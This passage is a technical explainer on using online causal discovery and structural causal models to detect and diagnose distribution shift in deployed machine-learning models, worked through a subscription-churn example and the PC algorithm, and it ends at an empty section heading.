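# Online causal discovery for detecting distribution shift and structural change in deployed machine-learning systems

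## What a deployed model assumes about its data

Online causal discovery estimates a graph of causes and effects from data that keep arriving, and revises the graph as they do. A model that predicts fraud, loan default or customer departures works only while new data remain much like the data it was trained on. Engineers can use the graph to notice when this stops being true and to investigate which part of the system producing the data has changed. The approach combines two fields that developed separately. Research on data streams has long dealt with detecting change, and research on causality provides a way to describe what changes.

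A deployed model receives features X and predicts an outcome Y. Standard learning theory assumes that all pairs (X, Y), past and future, are independent draws from one joint distribution P(X, Y). *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that some algorithms provably converge to the lowest achievable error on such data, but this guarantee no longer holds once the distribution changes. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of the data in use and that of the training data. When the shift unfolds over time, the streaming literature calls it concept drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives a useful equivalent definition. If each observation is paired with its arrival time T, there is no drift exactly when the data are statistically independent of T.

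### Two kinds of shift, and late labels

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X), and the classical typology classifies drift by which factor changes. A change in P(X) alone is called covariate shift or virtual drift. The model receives a different mix of cases, but the probability of each outcome for a given case stays the same. A change in P(Y | X) is called real drift, and it makes the rule the model learned out of date. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) illustrates virtual drift with a weather model that learned from autumn data and then receives winter data. It illustrates real drift with a diagnostic model facing new strains of an illness, so that the same symptoms now indicate a different disease. Both kinds can occur together, and either may happen abruptly, progress through intermediate stages, mix old and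 new cases for a while, or recur seasonally.

A change in P(X) shows in the features, which the system records at once. A change in P(Y | X) shows only in the outcomes, or labels, which tend to arrive late. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), fraud is discovered after an investigation or a chargeback, churn (a customer's departure) after a period of inactivity, and a loan default months after the loan. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) also describes the extreme case of infinite latency, in which the label never arrives.

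*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested what a monitor can detect during the "blind period" between a decision and its label. The study injected controlled drift into a fraud dataset of about 590,000 transactions and withheld the labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. A composite of label-free indicators detected covariate and mixed drift every time, but never detected real drift that left P(X) unchanged. No other statistic computed from the features would have done better, because its distribution would also have stayed the same. Fraudsters have a motive to cause this kind of drift by changing their methods while keeping the statistical profile of honest customers.

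How much a label delay matters depends on how fast the drift happens. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) expresses this as a ratio ρ = Δ/W, where Δ is the label delay and W is the time the drift takes to complete. At ρ = 0.25, the label arrives while the old relationship still partly holds. At ρ = 2, the drift is complete before labels from the old conditions arrive, so a model that trains on them learns a relationship that no longer holds.

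*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes delay in receiving labels from selection of which cases get labelled. If neither the delay nor the selection depends on the model or the outcome, the measured error rate is only out of date. But if a lender learns the outcome only for loans that its model approved, the measured rate is biased, and waiting will not correct it.

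### The ordinary monitors

A common way to monitor a model's inputs is to compare a recent window of values with a reference window from the training period, one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions of the two samples, Z = sup |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|. If both windows come from the same continuous distribution, Z has a known distribution, from which a p-value can be calculated. A model with K features needs K tests, and the Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate below α by raising an alarm only when the smallest p-value is under α/K. Each test concerns a single feature, so none of them can detect a change confined to the way two features vary together. A small p-value also does not measure harm to the model's predictions. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, applied the test to the same fraud dataset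 that Solozobov used and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted at p < 0.001 between the earlier and later parts of the data. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result, but the loss of predictive performance was absent or inconsistent.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It needs a kernel, which is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two observations are, for instance exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ). The squared discrepancy is

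MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(x, z),

where x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution and z and z′ from the current one. In words, it is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity across the groups. Shuffling the observations between the two windows many times shows how large the value gets by chance. With a suitable ("characteristic") kernel the discrepancy is a true distance between distributions, as *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains, so it is zero only when they coincide, and with enough data any change in P(X) will show. "Enough" can be a lot. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, simulated many shifts in two image datasets, and with 1,000 recent images their best version of MMD detected 61% of them, against 70% for the best set of Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. The latter caught 54% of large shifts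 from 20 images but needed 10,000 to catch the same share of small ones.

MMD returns a single number, which does not show which feature moved. Like any test on inputs, it gives no information about P(Y | X). Making it more sensitive does not make it a better measure of harm. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift even between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that researchers treat as one population. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Their check on the classifier's accuracy indicated that the shift was harmless.

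Error monitors track the model's mistakes instead. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which scores each prediction as right or wrong. After i labelled cases, it computes the error rate p_i and its standard deviation s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i), and it stores as p_min and s_min the values from when p_i + s_i was lowest. DDM issues a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min, then trains a new model on the cases since the warning. Suppose a model has been wrong on 10% of 900 cases. Then s_min is 0.01, the warning level is 0.12 and the drift level is 0.13. If the true error rate doubles to 20%, p_i + s_i reaches the warning level after roughly 100 more labelled cases and the drift level after roughly 230. After 9,000 cases at the 10% error rate, the same doubling would take about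 600 cases to reach the drift level, because the longer history dilutes the new errors.

In the original experiments, DDM sometimes reduced error substantially. On a stream whose classes swapped places halfway through, a neural network finished with an error rate of 0.019 with DDM and 0.489 without it. A perceptron, which can only draw a straight boundary, improved only from 0.126 to 0.115. DDM does not identify why the error rose, since either a harder mix of customers or a changed relationship between features and outcome can raise the average error. Its detection delay is counted only in labelled cases, so any wait for labels adds to that delay.

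ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids the dilution. It keeps a window of recent errors and looks for a point that splits the window into an older and a newer part with different averages. If the averages differ by more than a Hoeffding bound, a limit on how far averages of bounded values stray from each other by chance, ADWIN signals a change and discards the older part. The user sets a confidence parameter δ instead of a fixed window length, and the split shows roughly when the change happened. ADWIN also accepts any bounded number, whereas DDM needs each prediction marked right or wrong, and Dasari tried ADWIN as a trigger for retraining. But it tracks only the average loss of one model, so it misses any change that leaves that average the same, however much the change alters the system. Hinder and colleagues argue that loss-based detectors do not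 suit general monitoring because the link between a model's loss and drift in the data depends too heavily on the type of model.

None of the four methods identifies which part of the system changed. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts churn. If recorded listening activity falls, customers may have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave and the model may need retraining. But a faulty database join may instead have failed to match some customers to their listening events and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case nobody's behaviour has changed and the join needs repairing. The drop in the recorded feature can be the same in both cases.

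### Causal models and mechanisms

To tell such cases apart one needs a model of how the data come about. Take a simplified subscription service that records four variables for each customer: the price P, the usage U, a churn-risk score Y and the number of support contacts C. All are on scales where zero is the average. The service wants to predict Y, which it can work out only after the renewal season, from usage and support contacts, which it sees at once. The system behind the data is

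U = −0.5P + e₁
Y = −0.8U + e₂
C = 0.7Y + e₃

where P, e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). Higher prices reduce usage, lower usage raises the risk of leaving, and customers at risk contact support more often.

These equations form a structural causal model, in which each variable has one equation that sets its value from its direct causes and independent noise. The equations are assignments from cause to effect. The second gives the churn risk that results from a particular usage, but solving it for usage does not give the usage that results from a particular churn risk. The corresponding causal graph, here the chain P → U → Y → C, has an arrow from each direct cause ("parent") to its effect and contains no cycles. A variable's mechanism is its conditional distribution given its parents, so the mechanism of Y is the normal distribution with mean −0.8U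 and variance 1.

The joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms. With a lower-case p for probability densities, to keep them apart from the price,

p(P, U, Y, C) = p(P) p(U | P) p(Y | U) p(C | Y).

The same distribution has many other factorisations, such as one that starts from C and works backwards, but only this one has factors that match the steps that generate the data.

An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the others as they are. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, which cuts it off from its causes. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise but keeps the same parents. Observing a variable is different from intervening on it. Among customers whose support contacts are one unit above average, churn risk is 0.67 above average, because risk drives contacts. If the service raised contacts by one unit through a hard intervention,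 churn risk would not change, since no arrow leads from C to Y. Most drift in a deployed system is then an unannounced soft intervention. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to classify drift by causal origin.

A causal graph also has consequences that data can confirm or contradict. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, either of the two carries no further information about the other. Price and churn risk have a correlation of 0.30 in the example, but among customers with equal usage the price is no help in predicting churn risk. The graph shows this without any calculation, through a criterion by the name of d-separation. Consider every path between two variables, whatever the direction of its arrows. A set of known variables Z blocks a path if

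- the path contains a chain A → B → D or a fork A ← B → D whose middle variable B is in Z, or
- it contains a collider A → B ← D such that neither B nor any descendant of B is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. Suppose technical outages and churn risk both caused support contacts, making contacts a collider. Outages and churn risk would be independent, but among customers with many contacts, learning of an outage would make a high churn risk less likely, because the outage already accounts for the contacts.

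The Markov property means that d-separation in the graph implies conditional independence in the data. It holds for any structural causal model with independent noise terms. The noise terms are independent only if no hidden confounder (an unrecorded common cause) acts on two of the variables. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) describes this as a strong assumption to keep in mind in applications. Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov property, meaning that every conditional independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph. It can fail when effects cancel. Through usage, a unit of price adds 0.4 to churn risk (−0.5 times −0.8). If price also had a direct effect of −0.4, say because customers who pay more feel more committed, price and churn risk would be uncorrelated despite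 two causal paths between them. Causal discovery infers the graph from independences in the data, so it depends on faithfulness. Even when faithfulness holds, the independences may not determine the direction of every arrow, because the reversed chain C → Y → U → P implies the same ones.

The causal factorisation matters for monitoring because of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, the conjecture that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors. Schölkopf and colleagues derive it from the principle that mechanisms are autonomous, so changing one neither changes the others nor gives information about them. In their example, the distribution of altitudes differs between weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, but the dependence of temperature on altitude stays nearly the same because it is a matter of physics.

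In a non-causal factorisation, the same event tends to change many factors at once. Suppose the service spreads its prices more widely, so that the variance of P rises from 1 to 4. In the causal factorisation, p(P) changes and p(U | P) stays the same. In the reversed factorisation, into p(U) and p(P | U), both factors change. The variance of usage rises from 1.25 to 2, and the best guess of a customer's price from their usage goes from −0.4U to −U. Perry and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, a change in either mechanism of any cause-effect pair changes both factors of the reversed factorisation. The number of factors that change is therefore evidence about the direction of the arrows.

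Schölkopf and colleagues support the hypothesis with the autonomy principle and examples like the one above, but not with a count of real shifts, and later work mostly takes it as given. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), for instance, builds it into a Bayesian model as a prior that favours small probabilities of change for each mechanism. The formal version in Perry and colleagues requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not, so three changes out of four would qualify as sparse. The original wording covers only small changes, and a large one such as a pandemic could plausibly shift prices, usage and churn together. A hidden confounder can also make a single change look like several. If a rival's offer both draws customers away and cuts their usage, and the service does not record the offer, then p(U | P) and p(Y | U) will both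 appear to shift.

### The example's model and its baseline error

The best predictor of Y from U and C, in the sense of the smallest mean squared error, is the conditional mean of Y given both. Price can stay out of it, because usage d-separates price from churn risk and knowing C as well does not reopen the path. Usage alone gives Y a normal distribution with mean −0.8U and variance 1. Support contacts supply a second, noisier reading: dividing the last equation by 0.7 gives C/0.7 = Y + e₃/0.7, whose noise has variance 1/0.49. The two noise terms are independent and normal, so the right way to combine the readings is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, 1 for the first and 0.49 for the second:

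Ŷ = (1 × (−0.8U) + 0.49 × C/0.7) / (1 + 0.49) = (−0.8U + 0.7C)/1.49.

In decimals this is −0.537U + 0.470C. Substituting the structural equations into Y − Ŷ gives a prediction error of (e₂ − 0.7e₃)/1.49. The mean squared error is therefore (1 + 0.49)/1.49² = 1/1.49, or 0.671. A model that always guesses the average churn risk has a mean squared error of 1.8, and one that predicts from usage alone has a mean squared error of 1.

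## Which changes in the causal system harm a model

The churn predictor Ŷ = (−0.8U + 0.7C)/1.49 has a mean squared error of 0.671 as long as the equations behind its data hold. Some changes to those equations leave the error unchanged, and others nearly double it. The effect depends on where the change enters the causal graph and which variables the model uses. The classical split into changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y | X) doesn't capture either factor.

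### Five kinds of drift

Barboza and colleagues classify drift by the part of the structural causal model that changes. Each equation in the model has the form X_i = f_i(pa_i, e_i), where pa_i are the parents of X_i and e_i is its noise. A prime marks the version of a term that holds after the change.

Exogenous drift is a change in what enters the system from outside, P(e) ≠ P′(e). Since the noise terms aren't observed directly, the focus is on root variables, which have no parents, such as the price. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained on younger patients and then meets older ones. Every function f_i stays the same, and so does the distribution of Y given its parents. The restriction to roots matters because the definition, taken literally, would also cover the noise of Y itself. If the variance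 of e₂ rose from 1 to 2, the predictor's error would go from 0.671 to 2.49/1.49² = 1.122 without any change in a function. Since a mechanism is a whole conditional distribution, it is better to count this change in noise as a change in the mechanism of Y.

Endogenous drift is a change in the mechanism of a variable that has parents (f_i ≠ f′_i). For example, usage may respond less to price if the subscription service introduces an annual plan. In a medical example from Butler and colleagues, wider screening finds lung cancers earlier, so patients have lost less weight by diagnosis. All other mechanisms stay the same, but the distributions of the variable's descendants usually change too.

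Target drift is endogenous drift at Y, meaning that f_y ≠ f′_y. For example, a patient who develops resistance to a drug responds less to the same dose. Redefining Y can also cause target drift. When the criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, some patients' labels changed even though their illness was the same. Target drift changes P(Y | pa_y) but leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, including those by which Y affects its children.

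Confounder drift is a change in a variable on a backdoor path, which is a path between a feature and Y that begins with an arrow into the feature. For example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If typical severity changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as before. The distribution of recovery (Y) given all its parents, including severity, stays the same.

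Structural drift is a change in a variable's parent set, pa_i ≠ pa′_i. For example, demand for a product may depend only on its price until a new tax begins to affect demand directly. Variables whose parents stay the same can keep the same mechanisms. Statisticians use "structural change" more broadly, for any change in P(Y | X), such as a new regression coefficient. *Model-X Change-Point Detection of Conditional Distribution* (2025) tests for any such change, whether or not an edge has disappeared. Below, "structural change" means only a change in the graph.

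*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguished several sources of drift causally, including annotation shift (a new labelling policy) and acquisition shift (a new scanner or protocol). It predates the work of Barboza and colleagues, who believe that they are the first to define sources of drift this way. The five types have no separate category for acquisition shift, or for selection, where the data come to cover a different subset of cases. Butler and colleagues list selection, changed mechanisms and shifted hidden confounders as causes of a new P(Y | X). These three causes look the same statistically but need different remedies.

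### Which predictions a change can reach

To show which conditional distributions a change can affect, we can add a variable T to the causal graph. T is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism changes. If a set of features A d-separates Y from T, then Y is independent of T given A, so P(Y | A) is the same before and after the change. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) uses this rule to choose features for a model that must work in a new setting.

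The first proposition of Barboza and colleagues covers endogenous drift at a variable X_i when the mechanism of Y does not change, so T points only to X_i. The proposition has three parts.

1. P(Y | pa_y) does not change, because it is the mechanism of Y.
2. For an ancestor of X_i, the distribution of Y given that ancestor may change, because the ancestor's influence passes through X_i. If the effect of price on usage doubles from −0.5 to −1, the expected churn risk at a given price goes from 0.4P to 0.8P.
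3. If a descendant X_j d-separates X_i from Y, then P(Y | X_j) does not change. Every path from T to Y runs through X_i, and whatever blocks the stretch from X_i to Y blocks the whole path. If X_j leaves some path open, P(Y | X_j) may change.

The published proof of the third part sums over X_i and shows that X_i drops out of P(Y | X_j). It does not separately show that the remaining expression is the same before and after the change, but the argument with T does. Support contacts illustrate the open-path case. They are a descendant of usage but do not block the arrow from usage to churn risk, so the doubled price effect also changes the relationship between contacts and churn risk. The best slope for predicting Y from C alone rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

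The same event can therefore harm one model and not another. The doubled price effect does not affect the model that uses U and C, but the error of a model that predicts churn risk from price alone rises from 1.64 to 1.80. Barboza and colleagues match endogenous drift to the classical "real drift", a change in P(Y | X), but by their proposition this match holds only for some sets of features.

Their second proposition deals with a common cause H of a feature X and the target Y. Leaving out any other parents of Y,

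P(y | x) = Σ_h P(y | x, h) P(h | x).

The observed relation between X and Y, P(y | x), is an average of P(y | x, h) over H, weighted by P(h | x). The mechanism of Y, P(y | x, h), stays fixed. The weights are proportional to P(x | h) P(h), by Bayes' theorem, so they change when the distribution of H does. If someone instead sets X by intervention and H is held at a known value, then P(y | do(x), h) = P(y | x, h), which does not change. The overall effect of the intervention, P(y | do(x)), generally does change, because it is an average over the new distribution of H.

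Suppose that a rival's offers H reduce usage and raise churn risk, so that U = −0.5P − H + e₁ and Y = −0.8U + H + e₂. The slope of Y on U is then −0.8 − v/(1.25 + v), where v is the variance of H. If v rises from 0.25 to 1.25, the slope goes from −0.97 to −1.30, although no equation has changed. A model with H among its features would face only exogenous drift. For a model without it, *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out that P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can all shift at once. In one of the paper's simulations, Y rose with X inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data sloped downwards because the mean of the hidden variable differed between environments.

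### The errors in the running example

To see what each change does to the churn predictor, let the effect of usage on churn risk be −a and the effect of churn risk on contacts be b, so that Y = −aU + e₂ and C = bY + e₃. In training, a was 0.8 and b was 0.7. The prediction error of the fixed model is

Y − Ŷ = [(1.49 − 0.7b)Y + 0.8U − 0.7e₃]/1.49.

When b = 0.7, the factor in front of Y is 1, and when a = 0.8, the sum Y + 0.8U equals e₂. The resulting expression contains neither P nor e₁, so the error stays at 0.671 after a shift in the mean of P or any change in how usage is generated.

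If the effect of usage on churn risk halves to a = 0.4, then Y + 0.8U equals 0.4U + e₂. Usage has a variance of 1.25, so the mean squared error is (0.16 × 1.25 + 1 + 0.49)/1.49² = 0.761. If the edge from Y to C disappears instead, b is 0 and the prediction error becomes −0.263U + e₂ − 0.470e₃. Its mean square is 0.087 + 1 + 0.221, which comes to 1.307 when the terms are added before rounding. For comparison, a model that uses only usage predicts −0.8U.

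| Change | Error using U and C | Error using U alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.671 | 1.000 |
| Mean of P shifts | 0.671 | 1.000 |
| Effect of P on U doubles | 0.671 | 1.000 |
| Effect of U on Y halves | 0.761 | 1.200 |
| Effect of Y on C halves | 0.941 | 1.000 |
| Edge from Y to C disappears | 1.307 | 1.000 |

These figures assume that the service records usage correctly. If the faulty database join described by Leest and colleagues records a customer's usage as zero, the prediction is 0.7C/1.49 and the mean squared error is (1.8 + 0.49)/1.49² = 1.031. The recorded value is an effect of the true usage and does not cause churn, so a recording fault can do harm that a real change in usage does not.

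Support contacts are a descendant of the target, Y, and they affect the model in three ways. First, they reduce its error from 1 to 0.671 because they carry information about Y that usage lacks. Second, they partly hide target drift. When the effect of usage halves, the error rises by 0.2 in the model with usage alone but by only 0.09 in the model with both features, because contacts still follow the actual churn risk and pull the prediction towards it. An error monitor therefore has a smaller change to detect. Third, when the edge into contacts disappears, the error rises from 0.671 to 1.307, which is worse than if the model had never used contacts. Roughly half of that rise comes from lost information, and the rest comes from weights that now add noise.

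When a halves, the slope of C on U changes immediately from −0.56 to −0.28, before any label arrives. The target drift is visible in P(X) here because one feature is an effect of the target.

Whether the service should drop contacts to be safe depends on whether the mechanism of contacts can change. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define a set of predictors called the stable blanket. It excludes every child of Y whose own mechanism can change, along with all descendants of such a child. It consists of the remaining children, their other parents and the parents of Y. If only price and usage can change, the stable blanket is U and C. If the mechanism of contacts can change too, it is U alone. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, prove that, as long as the mechanism of Y does not change,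 the best predictor from the stable blanket never has a larger expected error than the best predictor from the parents.

Another experiment tested this on a physical device, a tunnel with a light source and sensors. The task was to predict a binary outcome derived from one infrared sensor, while an opponent altered the third pair of sensors to push the predictions down. The model that used all variables had the largest error once the opponent could make large alterations. A model that left out only the altered pair did best except at the smallest alterations. On unaltered data, it also beat a model that used only the light settings.

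It is hard to know in advance which child will change. Training data can help if they already contain such changes. A toy model by Pfister and colleagues has a cause, a target, and one effect whose level shifts between environments with variance V. Least squares gives the effect a weight of 1/(2 + V). The weight is only 0.1 when V is 8, but a model trained in a period without shifts gives the effect the maximum weight of 0.5.

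There is also evidence against routinely discarding non-causal features. Reddy and colleagues report a benchmark by Nastl and Hardt in which models with all features outperformed models with only the causal ones on 16 tabular datasets, in both new and familiar environments. They attribute this to the additional features acting as proxies for hidden confounders. The running example suggests a simpler reason that may also apply. Without contacts, the service's accuracy is 0.329 lower in normal times and 0.307 higher once the edge has gone, so a fixed model without contacts is better on average only if the edge is missing more than about 52% of the time. For rarer failures, it is better to keep the descendant and monitor its edge.

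*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) states that if the target's own mechanism can change (target drift), no subset of the features gives a stable predictor. This is because the graph then has an edge from T to Y, and no conditioning set can d-separate two variables joined by an edge. In the table, both errors rise when the effect of U on Y halves.

### Signatures in simulated streams

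Barboza and colleagues tested whether the five types look different in data. They designed three graphs with six to ten features, and the target had descendants only in the third. The streams came from a generator first described in *CaDrift* (2026). Each stream had 20,000 samples and a change every 2,000, and the system returned to its original form before each new change. The researchers averaged the results over ten streams for each graph and type. The target had five classes, and the equations linking the features were linear in one set of runs and nonlinear in another.

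The study measured marginal divergence, conditional divergence and accuracy. Marginal divergence was the maximum mean discrepancy between the features in a window of 200 samples and those in the original data. Conditional divergence was based on two logistic regressions, one fitted to the original data and the other to the current window. It was the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between their predicted class probabilities. Accuracy was that of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, which predicted each case before learning from it. The tree kept learning, so its accuracy could recover after a dip, unlike that of a frozen model.

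Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all raised both marginal and conditional divergence. The loss of accuracy was rated low to moderate for exogenous drift, moderate for confounder drift and moderate to high for endogenous drift. Target drift left marginal divergence flat, raised conditional divergence and usually reduced accuracy by a moderate to large amount. Structural drift had no consistent pattern, and in some cases accuracy fell noticeably while both divergences stayed low.

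The third graph reproduced the effects of support contacts. With linear equations, target drift caused no substantial loss of accuracy on this graph, which the paper attributes to the target's descendants. Accuracy fell most sharply under structural drift between samples 8,000 and 10,000, when the edge from the target to one of its children was removed.

These signatures distinguish target drift from the other types better than they distinguish the other types from one another. Three of the five types share the same pair of divergences, and their accuracy ratings overlap. The conditional measure is also flawed because it rose under exogenous drift, although P(Y | X) does not change when an observed root shifts in these graphs. It probably rose because the classes have irregular boundaries and logistic regression draws straight ones, so the best straight boundary depends on where the data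 lie. The marginal divergence does not always stay flat under target drift, either. According to the paper's corollary, target drift can change the distribution of the features whenever the target has descendants, as it does in the churn example.

A second experiment combined two changes. Exogenous and target drift together produced the marginal divergence of exogenous drift and a larger loss of accuracy than either type usually caused alone. The churn model behaves the same way. Its error is 0.761 if only the effect of usage halves and 0.833 if the average price also rises by 2, although the price rise alone does no harm. But endogenous drift alone also raises both divergences and causes a large loss of accuracy, so a compound change can be mistaken for a single one.

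Barboza and colleagues accept that distinct signatures do not make the changed mechanism identifiable. Identifying it from data may require that there are no hidden confounders, that faithfulness holds and that mechanisms change independently, and they consider these conditions hard to satisfy in practice. In the churn example, two different changes can produce the same observed distribution even when the graph is known. In the first case, the effect of usage on churn risk halves. In the second, that effect is intact, but the effect of churn risk on contacts halves and the variance of e₃ rises to 1.3675. In both cases C equals −0.28U plus noise of variance 1.49, so price, usage and contacts have exactly the same joint distribution. The model's error is 0.761 in the first case and 1.022 in the second, but no test can distinguish the two until labels arrive. This limit applies to attribution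 methods, which try to name the changed mechanism.

### The assumption behind each failure

Exogenous drift violates the assumption that inputs in deployment follow the training distribution. The churn model does not need this assumption, because its formula is correct for every value of U and C and the noise variance is constant. Fitted models seldom meet both conditions. In nonlinear simulations by Kühne and colleagues, even predictors built on stable features lost some accuracy when inputs moved to regions where the fit was poor, and larger training samples reduced the loss.

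Under endogenous drift, the model depends on the assumption that its features separate Y from whatever changes. This assumption fails when the model uses price as a proxy for usage, or when the variable that changes is a child of Y that the model relies on. Confounder drift violates the assumption that the distributions of unrecorded common causes stay fixed. Target drift violates the assumption that Y depends on its causes in a fixed way, which is the one assumption that invariant prediction methods cannot drop.

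Structural drift violates the assumption of a fixed graph, so engineers can no longer rely on the d-separations they used to choose the features. A new edge can do this as well as a lost one. If price acquires a direct effect of 0.5 on churn risk, usage no longer d-separates the two, and the churn model's error rises to 0.784. If the average price then rises by 2, which was harmless before the new edge appeared, the error increases to 1.234.

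## Learning the reference graph

So far, we have worked out the effects of each change from a known causal graph. In practice, a monitor has to start from an estimate of the graph during the training period, called the reference graph. Engineers can learn it from historical records, draw it from what they know about the system, or combine the two.

### Choosing the variables

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) sorts the quantities around a deployed model into three types. Data variables are what the system computes, such as features, predictions and the decisions based on them. Modulators are pipeline conditions that affect the computation, such as the model version or the age of a table. Random variables are real-world quantities that the system measures only through recorded proxies. If actual and recorded usage are separate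 nodes, the faulty database join from the churn example changes only the arrow between them. The map may also include causes that the model does not use, such as service outages or the economy, because they can explain shifts that the features cannot. The proposal still lacks controlled experiments and case studies.

Predictions belong in the graph, but they should be left out of the data given to a discovery algorithm. The churn prediction Ŷ is an exact function of usage and contacts. Given Ŷ and contacts, usage has no variation left, so a test would find it independent of churn risk and the algorithm could delete the true edge between them. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) points out that deterministic relations violate faithfulness. It is safer to add computed quantities to the graph by hand after discovery.

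If the inputs are images or text, the graph needs summary variables because single pixels or words make poor nodes. Some evidence suggests that such summaries can track a shift. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) measured how strongly concepts such as "yellow" and "convertible" contributed to an image model's output on car photographs. The scores correlated with the actual share of such cars from year to year, at 0.85 and 0.71.

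The evidence that learned summaries can support a causal graph is weaker. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovered the exact graph over four hidden yes-or-no variables, but from 10,000 artificial images of balls on a seesaw. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used real photographs from a light tunnel with controlled lamp colours and filter angles. Methods from three families all failed to recover these settings consistently. One method's estimates had a mean correlation with the true settings of 0.285 on real photographs, against 0.891 on simulated ones. Its graph also differed greatly between five runs on the same photographs. An ordinary model trained on labelled examples recovered the settings reliably. For a monitor, it therefore seems better to choose named quantities, such as image brightness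 or scanner type, and train a model to measure each one. Both studies used images, so it is an open question whether this also applies to text.

### The PC algorithm on the churn data

PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, relies on the fact that two variables share an edge exactly when no set of other variables makes them independent, provided that the Markov property and faithfulness hold and there are no hidden confounders. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes the steps. On a large sample from the churn system, they run as follows.

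1. Connect every pair of variables. Four variables give six edges.
2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent. All six pairs are correlated, from 0.20 for price and contacts to 0.68 for churn risk and contacts, so every edge stays.
3. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent given one neighbour. Price is independent of churn risk and of contacts given usage, and usage is independent of contacts given churn risk. This leaves P – U – Y – C.
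4. Repeat with sets of two neighbours, then three, and so on. No remaining variable has enough neighbours, so the deletions end.
5. Find the colliders. Where A – B – D is a path and A and D share no edge, orient it as A → B ← D if B was not in the set that made A and D independent. Here usage separated price from churn risk, and churn risk separated usage from contacts, so there is no collider.
6. Propagate the arrows. Where A → B meets an undirected edge B – D and A and D share no edge, orient it as B → D, because the opposite direction would create a new collider. Here there is no arrow to start from.

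The original PC algorithm deletes each edge immediately, so its result can depend on the order of the tests. According to *Causal discovery in high-dimensional, multicollinear datasets*, a variant called PC-stable avoids this by deleting edges only at the end of each round.

The output is the undirected chain P – U – Y – C, which represents an equivalence class of four graphs. Each graph has a different starting variable (price, usage, churn risk or contacts), and all its arrows lead away from that variable. All four imply the same independences, so collecting more data would not distinguish them.

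Background knowledge can narrow the choice among the four graphs. If the firm sets the price without regard to the other three variables, no arrow points into P, so the first edge is P → U. Step 6 then gives U → Y and Y → C, which completes the graph. Knowing only that contacts come last would exclude just one of the four. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026) note in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* that discovery methods can take such knowledge as lists of forbidden and required edges.

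The background knowledge has to be right, though. If the firm gives discounts to customers whose usage falls, there is an arrow from usage to price, and a constraint that forbids it would be wrong. Time order must also be based on when a quantity arises, not when the service records it. The service records churn risk (Y) after the renewal season, but that risk was driving support contacts (C) months earlier. Sorting by recording date would forbid the true arrow Y → C.

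With finite data, some wrong test results are harmless, while others reverse an arrow. At a 5% significance level and with 100 customers, a standard test misses the correlation between price and contacts almost half the time. This does not affect the final graph, because PC deletes that edge later. The same test misses the correlation between price and churn risk about 14% of the time. PC then records that the two are independent without conditioning on usage, and step 5 makes usage a collider, P → U ← Y, so the graph wrongly shows churn risk as a cause of usage. With 200 customers, the test misses this correlation less than 1% of the time.

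### Alternatives to PC

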